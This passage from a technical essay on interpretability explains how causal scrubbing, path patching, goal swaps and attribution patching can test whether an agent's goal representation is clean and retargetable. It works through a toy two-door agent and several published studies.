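| Planner's output | The turn, left | blue, red door on the right | computed from the rows below |
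| *g* | The instruction "blue" | blue, red door on the left | −1 |
| *s* | The red door on the right | red, red door on the right | −1 |
| *b* | Nothing | red, red door on the left | +1 |

The score for turning left is 2 × (−1) × (−1) + (+1) × (−1) = 1, so the agent turns correctly with probability 73%, down from 95%. The drop comes entirely from *b*, which now carries the wrong instruction for the layout the planner receives.

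The donor for the planner's output can have a different instruction from the reference input because the interpretation graph represents that output only as a turn. "Blue" with the red door on the right also requires a left turn, so under the hypothesis the whole plan can come from that input. From then on, *g* and *s* have to agree with this donor rather than with the original reference input.

As a result, the planner always receives a goal and a situation that occur together somewhere in the data. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* proves a general version of this: each combination of values entering a node of the interpretation graph occurs just as often as it does on ordinary inputs, and the donors are otherwise as random as possible. If the goal of opening a chest occurs only in rooms with chests, scrubbing will never give the planner that goal with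 a room that has none. But this guarantee does not cover activations outside the interpretation graph. A second copy of the goal, like *b*, could still encode the goal of opening a chest while *s* describes a room without one.

### Which claims the replacements test

Resampling *g* tests claim (b), that the goal representation carries only the goal. The donor has the same goal but usually a different situation, so if the activation also carries the layout or the chosen move, the planner will usually receive the wrong layout or move. The agent has only two layouts, so half the draws for *g* have the same layout as the original run. With 40 equally common mazes, only one draw in 40 would.

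Resampling *s* from an input with the same situation but a different goal tests claim (a), that the goal affects the action only through its representation. If the activations that describe the corridor also contained a faint copy of the instruction, and the planner used it, the goal would have a bypass path through the situation node. Resampling from a donor with the other instruction would disrupt that path.

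Resampling everything else at random also tests claim (a), because it cuts every bypass path outside the situation node at once. But it also removes all other information the interpretation omits, so a drop in performance may come from the loss of a second copy of the goal or of information unrelated to goals, such as the agent's speed. The experimenter can tell which by adding the suspected variable to the interpretation graph and scrubbing again, or by patching individual paths.

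Resampling the planner's output tests whether that output contains anything beyond the turn. It barely tests claim (c), that the same planner components serve every goal. The agent with separate routines for "red" and "blue" would pass without any loss, because both routines write the same kind of output. It would also pass the replacements of *g* and *s*, so it would get a perfect score on the five-node graph even though claim (c) is false for it.

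To test claims (c) and (d), the experimenter has to include parts of the planner in the interpretation graph. The tests then follow from the graph, so the experimenter does not have to design each one. If one node is the distance to the target, the algorithm will draw donors with the same distance and a different target, as claim (c) requires. If other nodes hold the predicted result of each available move, the algorithm will replace those predictions with equivalent ones from other mazes, which helps test claim (d), that the planner searches.

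All these replacements require exact agreement, so if *s* includes the agent's position to six decimal places, the current input may have no donor except itself. One option is to allow donors that agree only approximately. Redwood Research experimented with a version of this but had not resolved several conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses. It also acknowledged that the standard method is inconsistent, because it requires perfect matches between inputs while researchers accept hypotheses that preserve performance only imperfectly.

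### Giving each route its own input

Several later components in a network may read the same activation. If the experimenter replaces it, they all receive the same new value. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it can give each component a value from a different donor. It does this through treeification, which treats the network as a tree with a separate copy of each shared part for every route that passes through it.

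Jenner and colleagues illustrate treeification with four nodes. A is the input, B reads A, C reads both A and B, and D reads B and C and produces the output. Three routes lead from input to output: A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D. If the experimenter replaces B and C in the ordinary graph, the output depends on at most two donor inputs. Treeification makes two copies of B and three of A, so the output can depend on three different inputs. Each activation is still one that the network could compute from its own inputs, and the experimenter only chooses what to feed into each copy of A.

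For a planner, this is a more demanding test of claim (b). Suppose one component rates the left turn, another rates the right turn, and both read the goal representation. In a treeified run, the first might receive "red" from an input with the red door on the left, and the second from an input with the red door on the right. This difference has no effect if the representation holds only the goal, but if it also holds some of the layout, the two components will receive conflicting information and their ratings may be inconsistent.

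The running time can grow exponentially because of these copies. Suppose a planner has two components at each stage, and each takes input from both components of the stage before. The number of routes into a component then doubles with every stage. After 10 stages there are 1,024, and after 20 there are over a million. A program can follow the routes one at a time without storing the whole tree, but it still has to compute each one.

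The two-door agent is far too small for the number of inputs to matter, but even modest networks need many. In its parentheses study, Redwood Research combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. Of these, 42 fed into a single attention head, one for each position in the string. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because it requires a partial run of the network for each of exponentially many routes.

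That study's method, which removes connections from a network's graph one at a time to see which are needed, avoids the problem by testing only simple hypotheses, in which each path either matters or doesn't. Nodes that matter keep their original values, and all the others take theirs from one donor. For an agent, this would be a way to look for bypass paths with little computation. But it would never resample the goal representation from another input with the same goal, so it could not test claim (b). Jenner and colleagues suggest saving computation by following only a small random part of the tree, but they did not know how strict the method would remain.

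### Loss recovered

Redwood Research's percentage scale compares the scrubbed loss with the intact network's loss and with the shuffled loss, which comes from pairing the network's outputs with the correct answers to randomly chosen inputs:

**loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)**

For the two-door agent, the loss on a single choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct door. If the logit for that door is *L*, this equals ln(1 + e^(−*L*)). The calculation has four steps:

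- **Original loss.** The logit is 3 on every input, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−3)) = 0.049.
- **Scrubbed loss.** The route through *g* still contributes 2, because *g* and *s* come from donors that agree with each other on the correct turn. The route through *b* contributes +1 or −1 with equal chance. The logit is therefore 3 or 1, with losses of 0.049 and 0.313, and the average is 0.181.
- **Shuffled loss.** Half of the shuffled labels are right and half are wrong. The losses are 0.049 and 3.049, and the average is 1.549.
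- **Loss recovered.** (1.549 − 0.181) / (1.549 − 0.049) = 0.912, or 91.2%.

These averages are exact because the agent has only four possible inputs. A real experiment has to estimate the scrubbed loss from a sample of runs. For this agent, the standard error would be about 0.9 percentage points with 100 runs and about 0.2 with 2,000.

The score is more informative when we compare several hypotheses about the same agent:

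| Where the goal is, under the hypothesis | Logit for the correct door after scrubbing | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* and *b* together | 3 | 0.049 | 100% |
| *g* only | 3 or 1 | 0.181 | 91.2% |
| *b* only | 3 or −1 | 0.681 | 57.8% |
| Neither | 3 or −3 | 1.549 | 0% |

The ranking is right because *g* matters more than *b* and a complete account needs both. For the agent that stores only the turn, *t*, the mistaken hypothesis that *t* is the goal would also score 0%, because half of the donors with the same instruction have the opposite layout.

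The last row of the table also shows why step 4 of the algorithm uses a single donor for all the activations that have no partner. If *g* and *b* came from separate donors, they would often carry opposite instructions and partly cancel. The logit would be 3, 1, −1 or −3 with equal chance, and the false hypothesis that the goal does not matter would score 24.5%. As Redwood Research points out, the result would also depend on the arbitrary choice of whether to draw *g* and *b* as one node or two. Activations that feed into different important nodes do get separate donors, unless the hypothesis specifies that they share one.

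Chan and colleagues describe the percentage as an aid for comparing losses, and note that it can exceed 100% or fall below zero. It does not measure the share of the agent's behaviour that the hypothesis explains. The shuffled-label baseline is also very easy to beat when the agent is confident, because confident wrong answers produce a high loss. An agent that gave each door an even chance would have a loss of 0.693, which scores 57.0%. The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, and someone with no explanation could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Because the score compares average losses, better results on some inputs can also hide worse results on others.

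The result also depends on how we remove the bypass path. If we set *b* to its mean of 0 instead of resampling it, the logit is always 2, the loss is 0.127 and the score rises to 94.8%. The score rises because the bypass path now adds nothing to the logit, whereas resampling gives *b* the wrong value half the time.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found the same difference in trained networks. The study trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their computations easier to trace. It then looked for the parts responsible for simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Even these explanations did not fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing. To check whether activations with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable, the study restricted each activation to two values, which worked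 for some tasks but not for others. In early tests, the explanations also had much more trouble passing when the supposedly irrelevant activations were resampled than when they were mean-ablated, the method the study used instead.

Resampling is a better choice than mean ablation here. Mean ablation makes an explanation of the two-door agent look better than it is, and this test needs to detect agents that, like this one, have a second copy of their goal. The study argues that mean ablation is unlikely to have this effect, since an unusual activation should harm a network more often than help it. That may be true for many tasks.

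### Why scrubbing tests only invariance

In every scrubbed run, the reference input fixes the correct action in advance, and the replacements should preserve it. Jenner and colleagues consider this a basic difference from the method of Geiger and colleagues, which also changes the interpretation graph. Causal scrubbing changes only the network, and only in ways that should leave the values in the interpretation graph unchanged. It therefore tests invariance, meaning whether behaviour stays the same when it should.

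Retargeting an agent requires its behaviour to change, as in a goal swap, which replaces the goal but keeps the layout. Causal scrubbing never performs a goal swap. When it brings in a different goal, as in the first row of the worked example, it also changes the layout so that the correct turn stays the same.

Some scrubbed runs happen to contain the same activations as a goal swap. Suppose the reference input is "blue" with the red door on the left, *g* comes from another "blue" input, and *s* and *b* both come from "red" with the red door on the left. The planner then receives the same activations as if the agent had run on "red" with *g* overwritten by its "blue" value. If the agent performed perfectly on every scrubbed run, and the dataset paired every goal with every situation, goal swaps would also work within that dataset.

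An average score does not support this conclusion. The two-door agent scores 91.2% because its logit is 3 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. Another agent could get the same score with a logit of 3 in 95.6% of runs and −3 in 4.4%. Those failures might all involve one rare goal that reaches the planner only through a bypass path, in which case overwriting the goal representation would never make the agent pursue that goal.

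Testing a coarser hypothesis might not involve replacing *g* separately from *b*. If the interpretation graph has a single node that takes in the whole input and returns a turn, for example, the two-door agent scores 100% without any such test. The network could then get a perfect score however it represents the goal, or even if it doesn't represent the goal at all.

A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether the method could include replacements that should change behaviour, and check that they do. The team replied that this might be a good idea, but that such replacements could put the network into states it never enters on real inputs. A hypothesis could then fail the test even if it correctly described how the network normally works. This is a concern for goals like opening a chest, but much less of one at the T-junction.

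## Path patching and goal swaps

Path patching helps locate the route through the network responsible for a low causal scrubbing score, which the score alone does not identify. It feeds a donor input along chosen routes and keeps every other route on the reference input, so an experimenter can look for bypass paths and trace them. Path patching also helps test whether the agent would pursue a new goal, which a high scrubbing score does not show. In this test, called a goal swap, the experimenter changes only the goal representation and checks whether the agent's action changes accordingly.

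### How path patching works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁. Each layer reads a running total, which starts as the input *x*, and adds its own output to it:

output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Suppose the hypothesis is that *f*₁ makes no use of what *f*₀ computes. Only the path through *f*₀ and then *f*₁ is then unimportant, so the experimenter feeds the donor to that path alone:

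patched output = *f*₁(*f*₀(donor) + reference) + *f*₀(reference) + reference

Replacing the output of *f*₀ everywhere would also have changed what it adds directly to the total, so replacing whole components could not test this claim on its own. Path patching gives each path its own copy of the input, a step called treeification that causal scrubbing also uses.

The score takes five steps:

1. Draw a reference input and a donor input.
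2. Run the network with the reference input on the important paths and the donor on all the others.
3. Measure how far the output is from the network's normal output on the reference input. The measure might be the absolute change in loss, with the reference input always supplying the correct answer.
4. Average this distance over many pairs. The result is the average unexplained effect, which is zero if the unimportant paths really make no difference.
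5. Do the same with the donor on every path, which gives the average total effect.

**proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)**

A hypothesis that no path matters scores 0%. The score can fall below zero, because mixing two inputs sometimes disturbs the output more than replacing the input entirely. Unlike in causal scrubbing, gains on some inputs cannot cancel out losses on others, because the experimenter measures the distance for each pair before averaging.

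Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Each run needs only two inputs, while causal scrubbing can need dozens. All the unimportant paths share one donor, partly so that a program can compute each donor activation once and reuse it. Sharing a donor also gives sensible results when paths cancel out. Suppose one layer copies the instruction forward and a later layer erases the copy. Changing only one of these paths leaves a remainder that affects the output, but the two still cancel if both change to the same donor.

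Because its hypotheses do not specify what a node represents, path patching cannot test claim (b), that the goal representation carries only the goal.

### Testing for bypass paths

Claim (a) was that the goal affects the action only through the goal representation. To test it, the experimenter treats the paths through *g* as important and all others as unimportant, then predicts that the output will not change when the unimportant paths carry activations from the donor input. The donor should have the same situation as the reference input but a different goal.

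The donor's situation has to match because the path that carries the layout to the planner also avoids *g*. A donor with the opposite layout would give the planner false information about the doors, so the agent would go wrong even without a bypass path. With a matching layout, *s* keeps its value, but the donor still changes any trace of the instruction stored alongside it.

An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows that a well-matched donor can exclude components that adding noise would pick out. They gave the language model GPT-2 small the words "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. The model continued with another number about 88% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same to another head lowered it to 83.9%, but feeding either head a different number left it at about 88%. The researchers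 suggest that these heads help the model recognise that there is a number, whichever number it is. Similarly, a donor that differs only in its goal excludes components that merely help an agent see the corridor.

For the two-door agent, take the instruction "red" with the red door on the left as the reference input, and "blue" with the same layout as the donor:

| Input on each path | *g* | *b* | *s* | Logit for the red door | Loss |
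|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference everywhere | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0.0486 |
| Reference through *g*, donor elsewhere | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0.3133 |
| Donor everywhere | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 3.0486 |

The unexplained effect is 0.3133 − 0.0486, or 0.265, and the total effect is 3.0. The other three reference inputs give the same figures, so the proportion explained is 1 − 0.265/3.0 = 91.2%. This equals the loss recovered under causal scrubbing, because the rise in loss and the total there are each half the path patching figures. Random donors for *b* don't raise the loss in half the runs, and shuffled labels are correct half the time.

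The figure makes the bypass path look minor, although it supplies a third of the agent's logit. If we measure the distance between outputs in logits, the unexplained effect is 2 out of 6, so the proportion explained is only 66.7%. As with loss recovered, the agent's confidence makes the baseline easy to beat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with a uniform guess instead. An even guess between the doors would raise this agent's loss by 0.645, and using that as the denominator gives a score of 58.9%.

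### Swapping the goal

In a goal swap, the experimenter runs the agent on the reference input and replaces only *g* with the donor's value. If the interpretation graph is correct, the agent will now do what the donor's goal requires in the reference input's situation.

Suppose the instruction is "red" and the red door is on the left. Setting *g* to −1, its value for "blue", makes the score for turning left 2 × (−1) × (+1) + (+1) × (+1) = −1. The logit is therefore 1 in favour of the blue door, and the agent turns right with probability 73%. The swap succeeds even though *b* still encodes "red" and adds 1 to the score for turning left.

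A successful swap shows only that the route through *g* is stronger than the bypass path. If the two routes contributed 2 and 1.9 to the logit, the swapped agent would still favour the new door, with probability 52%. The strength of the new preference is more informative than the choice. The blue door's logit is 3 in an ordinary "blue" run and 1 after the swap. This drop of 2 is twice the bypass path's contribution, because that path now counts against the blue door instead of for it.

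Goal swaps between inputs with the same layout create the same activations as the bypass test. Keeping "red" in *g* and feeding "blue" everywhere else is equivalent to running the agent on "blue" and writing "red" into *g*. Experimenters often judge a goal swap only by which action is now most likely, whereas in the bypass test they compare the whole output with that of an ordinary "red" run. Anyone who has already done the swaps can therefore test for bypass paths by making this stricter comparison.

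Geiger and colleagues connect these measurements to causal mediation analysis, where the idea of a complete mediator comes from. The total effect is how much the output changes when the input changes. The indirect effect is how much it changes when only the mediator changes, and the direct effect is how much it changes when everything except the mediator changes. For our agent, changing "red" to "blue" lowers the logit for the red door by 6 in total, by 4 indirectly through *g* and by 2 directly, so *g* is not a complete mediator.

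These effects add up in logits but not in losses. Overwriting *g* with "blue" in a "red" run raises the loss by 1.265, or 42% of the total effect. Restoring *g* to "red" in a "blue" run lowers the loss by 2.735, or 91%. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a gap between two such percentages measures an interaction between a component and the routes around it, and that the gap disappears when their effects add. In a transformer, every component has routes around it, because the running total carries earlier information past each layer.

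In a trained network, restoring an activation can have a much larger effect than overwriting it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence like "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to". Restoring one attention head in a run on an altered sentence improved the logit difference between the names by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Overwriting the same head in a normal run reduced the difference by only 0.29. A failed goal swap is therefore weak evidence that an activation is unrelated to the goal.

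### Interchange intervention accuracy

Goal swaps are what Geiger and colleagues call interchange interventions, which make the same replacement in the network and in the interpretation graph. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. If the reference input is 1, 3, 5 and the donor input is 4, 5, 6, putting the donor's partial sum (4 + 5 = 9) into the reference run should give 9 + 5 = 14. If overwriting an activation with its value from the donor run makes the network output 14, this is evidence that the activation holds the partial sum.

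Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such replacements for which the network and the interpretation graph give the same output. If the donor is always the same as the reference input, the measure is just how often the network and the graph agree in ordinary use. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can behave perfectly and still have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy, because it may reach the right answers in a different way from the graph.

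This table compares four candidates for the goal representation in the two-door agent. Every donor has a different goal from the reference input, and the network's output counts as its more likely turn:

| Candidate | Proportion explained in the bypass test | Swap accuracy, same layout | Swap accuracy, opposite layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| *b* | 57.8% | 0% | 0% |
| *g* and *b* together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
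| The final score for turning left | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The final score passes the bypass test perfectly because every path runs through it, even though it is the finished decision. Only donors with the opposite layout show that it isn't the goal, as they did for the stored turn, *t*. The table also shows that swap accuracy alone cannot distinguish *g* from the complete answer, *g* and *b* together.

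Accuracy also depends on which pairs the experimenter includes. If donors are random and there are two equally common goals, half the donors will have the same goal as the reference input. An activation that the network never uses would then score 50%, because half the time the right prediction is that nothing changes. With five goals it would score at least 20%. Experimenters should therefore report swaps between different goals separately.

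Jenner and colleagues point out that even perfect accuracy does not establish the whole interpretation graph, because the method compares only final outputs. Geiger's group has proved that perfect accuracy is enough when the graph has a single intermediate variable. If swaps of *g* always succeed, this supports the claim that *g* acts as the goal, but it leaves open whether the graph's steps inside the planner exist.

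### Tracing a failure to particular paths

When the bypass test fails, it helps to find out first which inputs are responsible. One method is what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call path patching attribution, in which the experimenter fixes one reference input, averages over many donors, and keeps the sign of the change in loss. They used it on a small language model with two attention heads thought to continue repeated sequences. One text mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. The patched model did better than the original on "Jazz", because the original predicted "Folk" again, but worse on names such as "Newport" when they reappeared. The researchers therefore proposed that one of the heads also made any word more likely if it had already occurred. Adding the paths needed for this improved the explanation.

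For an agent, the equivalent is to break down the bypass test results by goal and situation. A failure confined to one rare goal suggests a separate route for that goal, whereas a small failure across all goals and situations suggests a general second copy like *b*.

The next step is to find the paths that bypass *g*. In the two-door agent, the only candidates are the routes through *b* and *s*. Feeding the donor to *b* alone lowers the logit from 3 to 1, and feeding it to *s* alone leaves the logit at 3, so the bypass path runs through *b*.

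Real networks have too many paths to test them all, so experimenters usually work backwards from the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the standard procedure. The experimenter patches each connection into the output and drops it if the effect is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the experimenter keeps it and tests the connections that feed it. To trace a bypass path this way, the experimenter would use donors with a different goal and hold *g* at its reference value throughout. The remaining connections are candidates for the bypass path.

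Sometimes the question is whether one component passes the goal directly to another. Geiger and colleagues describe this kind of path patching as one replacement inside another:

1. Run the network on the reference input, but give the sending component its donor activation. Freeze the components between sender and receiver at their reference values.
2. Record the activation that the receiving component now produces.
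3. Run the network on the reference input again, replace only the receiver's activation with the recorded one, and measure the output.

If the other components are not frozen, the signal between two components may travel through a third. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the other components unfrozen and acknowledges that its scores do not establish that two attention heads communicate directly.

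One connection usually belongs to many paths, so a high score for the connection does not identify the path responsible. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) isolate complete paths instead. They calculate how the donor would change the first component's message, pass only that change to the next component, and continue to the output. They leave everything off the path unchanged. Their search starts at the output and extends a partial path only if its effect is large enough. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, it recovered 97.5% of the components that earlier researchers identified by hand, but only 47.6% of the connections. It did much worse on Qwen-2.5, a model with more layers, probably because it covered too few of the possible paths.

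Effects measured separately may not sum to their combined effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the 26 attention heads known to matter for the name task, which lowered the logit difference by about 4.8. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other heads help when the 26 are working but favour the wrong name once the 26 are replaced. After tracing a bypass path, the experimenter should therefore add it to the important paths and repeat the whole test. Adding the route through *b* brings our agent to 100%. Swapping *g* and *b* together gives the new door a logit of 3, the same as in an ordinary run.

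### Estimating effects with gradients

The bypass test and the goal swap are cheap, since each pair of inputs needs only one ordinary run to collect activations, one patched run and a normal run for comparison. Searching for the responsible paths costs much more because every connection needs its own patched run. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

**estimated effect = gradient × change in activation**

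The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass computes it for every activation, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the version for connections, which also takes a small, constant number of passes instead of one run per connection.

The estimate goes wrong when the output does not change at a steady rate. At a logit of 3, our agent is so confident that a small change in *b* barely affects its loss. The gradient predicts that changing *b* to −1 will raise the loss by 0.095, when the true rise is 0.265. For *g*, the prediction is 0.190 and the true rise is 1.265. An experimenter relying on these estimates could easily overlook the bypass path. Measuring the logit instead of the loss would make the estimate exact here, because the logit changes at a steady rate as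 *b* or *g* changes. In a deep network, logits can also change at an uneven rate. *Beyond Patching* describes a partial remedy, which is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to the component being changed. They estimate the curvature of this response with one more backward pass, which gives a correction and a warning score. The score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. For *b* it is 0.95, well above the 0.3 at which they suggest checking an estimate. In one of the models they tested, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though most of the estimates it flagged had smaller errors.

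The correction works better on some tasks than others. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step correction reduced the error from 20% to 4%. For recalling facts, the same correction reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. In the smaller Pythia-410M, a single-step correction on the name task overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%.

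Other methods correct gradient estimates differently. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient with coefficients designed to pass importance backwards more stably. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradient estimates and 0.956 for RelP. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task. Learning these errors from a few exact measurements cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. This could suit agents in simulated worlds, where an experimenter can generate thousands of similar inputs.

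These results all come from language models, where gradient estimates sometimes fail completely. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, could not find reasonably accurate explanations with gradient methods. It used exact patching instead, and reduced the computation by searching only the attention heads. For a trained agent, gradients are a reasonable way to choose which paths to examine first, but a small estimate should not count as evidence that a path carries no information about the goal.

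## Telling a search from stored responses

Goal swaps, path patching and causal scrubbing of the five-node graph all treat the planner as a single unit. An agent could therefore pass all three tests even if its goal representation only selected one of several stored tables of responses. In that case, claim (c), that one planner serves every goal, and claim (d), that the planner searches, would both be false.

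### Why a stored table passes

Two agents can both store the goal and the situation cleanly but use them differently. One works out a plan from them. The other has a table for each goal, listing an action for every situation, and uses its goal representation to select the table. If the agents choose the same action with the same confidence for every tested pair of goal and situation, they are extensionally equal on those inputs.

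The planner always receives a pair from the tested set, whatever the experimenter writes into the goal and situation nodes. The two agents respond identically to every such pair, so they get the same loss recovered, proportion explained and swap accuracy. The only other thing the experimenter replaces is the planner's output, which is just an action in both agents. More runs would repeat the same pairs, so they would not help tell the agents apart.

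*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with two sorting methods. Quicksort picks an item, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. Mergesort sorts two halves of the list and then merges them. Both produce the same sorted list, so a hypothesis with one node labelled "sorts the list" is true of either, and causal scrubbing cannot show which one a network uses. The paper also reports a small experiment on a graph built to answer a yes-or-no question about two digits in several steps. A hypothesis that described the whole calculation as one operation and the accurate hypothesis both had a scrubbed loss of 0, while random labels gave 0.49.

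The one-step hypothesis is true, but it claims only that this part of the graph computes the right answer somehow. It is easy to mistake a node label such as "planner" for a description of the method. Scheurer and colleagues add that the equality holds only on the test inputs, and that two methods that agree on those inputs may differ widely on others. This matters for retargeting, because a planner might work for a new goal, but a set of tables would have no entries for it.

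### A table version of the T-junction agent

We can write the agent that has separate routines for "red" and "blue" as two tables. Each routine becomes a unit that stores the two answers for its colour and outputs 0 when the instruction names the other colour. The score for turning left is the sum of the two units' outputs.

| Instruction | Red door | Red unit | Blue unit | Score for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
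| red | left | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| red | right | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| blue | left | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| blue | right | 0 | +3 | +3 |

As before, this agent passes goal swaps and causal scrubbing of the five-node graph. Its loss is 0.049 on every input.

If the red unit belongs to a shared planner and records which side the target door is on, its activation should be interchangeable between any two inputs with the target on the same side, whatever the colour. For example, when the instruction is "red" and the red door is on the left, the donors are inputs with the target on the left. Half of them have the same instruction and supply +3. The other half have the instruction "blue" and the red door on the right, and they supply 0. With a donor from the second half, both units are 0, so the agent turns at random and its loss is 0.693. The mean loss on "red" inputs rises from 0.049 to 0.371, which shows that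 the red unit does not record the target's side for both colours.

On "blue" inputs, the same replacement lowers the mean loss to 0.026, because half of the donors now add 3 to the logit for the correct door. The average over both instructions is 0.198, or 90.0% loss recovered. An experimenter who saw only that average might accept the false hypothesis, so it is important to report each goal's result separately.

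Now suppose the experimenter resamples both units together from one donor. With the target on the left, the donor supplies either +3 and 0 or 0 and +3. Both pairs sum to +3, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. A hypothesis that treats the two units as one node called "target side" therefore passes, even though the agent uses a separate stored answer for each colour.

It passes because the two units together contain the agent's choice, and the donors share that choice. A node placed after the choice of action passes for any network that chooses correctly and with steady confidence, whether the network searched or looked up a stored answer.

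*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, as it navigated an environment. Moving either the agent or its goal changed which actions were best. Replacing the activations at one layer never changed the model's action in 456 runs, while replacing them at all layers always did. In 144 control runs where the best action was the same for both inputs, the action never changed, which shows that patching did not damage the model. But replacing every layer's activations also replaces whatever the model has already decided, so the resulting changes in action reveal little about how it decides.

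### Naming the variables inside the planner

The remedy is to name variables inside the planner and resample each one between inputs that share its value but have different goals. At the T-junction, the side of the target and the correct turn are the same thing, but in a maze the way to a target in the north may begin with a step south. If the agent plans by comparing moves, its planner might contain these variables:

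| Variable | What the donor must share | What the donor should differ in |
|---|---|---|
| Target location | The target's square | The object the agent is after |
| Predicted next square for each move | That square | The goal and the target's location |
| Distance from that square to the target | The distance | The goal and the target's location |
| Candidate plan | The sequence of moves | The goal the plan would reach |

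The first variable works like the distances to a key and a gem in the earlier example. If the experimenter can swap the activation that represents the target's location between runs with different objects on the same square, that supports claim (c) for the part of the planner after that activation.

The predicted squares and distances are relevant to claim (d) because an agent with a stored move for each situation does not need them. Such an agent's activations might still contain something correlated with distance, but resampling that activation alone would not affect its performance because the agent never uses it. Causal scrubbing avoids this problem by also resampling everything the hypothesis leaves out. This would include the stored moves the agent relies on, so its performance would collapse.

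Scheurer and colleagues also showed how much a test gains from checking intermediate steps. They built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, and tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. All 24 orders give the same total, but their partial sums can differ. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss rose with the number of partial sums a hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the first two digits did not change the loss, because their sum stayed the same.

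Each named step could itself use a lookup table. For example, an agent might predict its next square from a stored list of which squares are connected. The process can still reasonably be called a search, just as someone who plans a journey with a railway timetable is still planning. Retargeting depends on whether the stored entries are specific to a goal. An agent can use a list of connected squares to pursue a new goal, but not a list of the right moves for reaching the key.

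### A path-finding network with changing goals

The closest published test of this kind used a transformer that finds paths in trees. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave the network a list of the connections between 16 numbered nodes, followed by a goal and the root of the tree. The goal was a randomly chosen node at the end of a branch, and the network had to output the path from the root to that node. After training on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of those possible, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

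The network has six layers with one attention head each. The first layer labels each node with the number of its parent, the node directly above it. Each later layer can look up the parent of the node it has reached, so the network climbs from the goal towards the root, one level per layer and at most five levels. When the climb reaches the node just below the current position on the path, that node is the next step.

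If this account is right, the head in layer 3 supplies the node two levels above the goal. Suppose the goal is node 12 in one tree and node 5 in another, but node 9 is two levels above the goal in both. That head's output should then be interchangeable between the two trees. Brinkmann and colleagues tested each head by causal scrubbing, replacing its output with its output from a second tree that had the same node at the relevant level. For paths of up to five steps, they recovered close to 100% of performance, on a scale where a uniform guess scores 0%.

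This experiment supports claim (c) because it swaps a planner's intermediate results between inputs that can have different goals. However, the published result is an average over goals, and the procedure did not require the two goals to differ. A stricter version would use only pairs of inputs with different goals and report each goal separately.

On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers do something else, and when the researchers resampled them in the same way, the network became confidently wrong. On these paths, the network relies partly on pieces of path that it works out at spare positions in its input. The goal cannot influence these pieces because the spare positions come before it, and information in this type of transformer flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The network also uses a rule of thumb that favours branches that continue over those that end at once,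 regardless of the goal. Both are general-purpose heuristics of the kind Wentworth had in mind.

The study provides less evidence about claim (d), because only one route leads from any goal up to the root and the network never has to compare alternatives. The network computes its plan in steps instead of retrieving it whole, but whether that counts as a search depends on the definition.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

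Sokoban requires more planning. The player moves around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Three studies examined agents with the same design, DRC, which runs three recurrent layers three times before every move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

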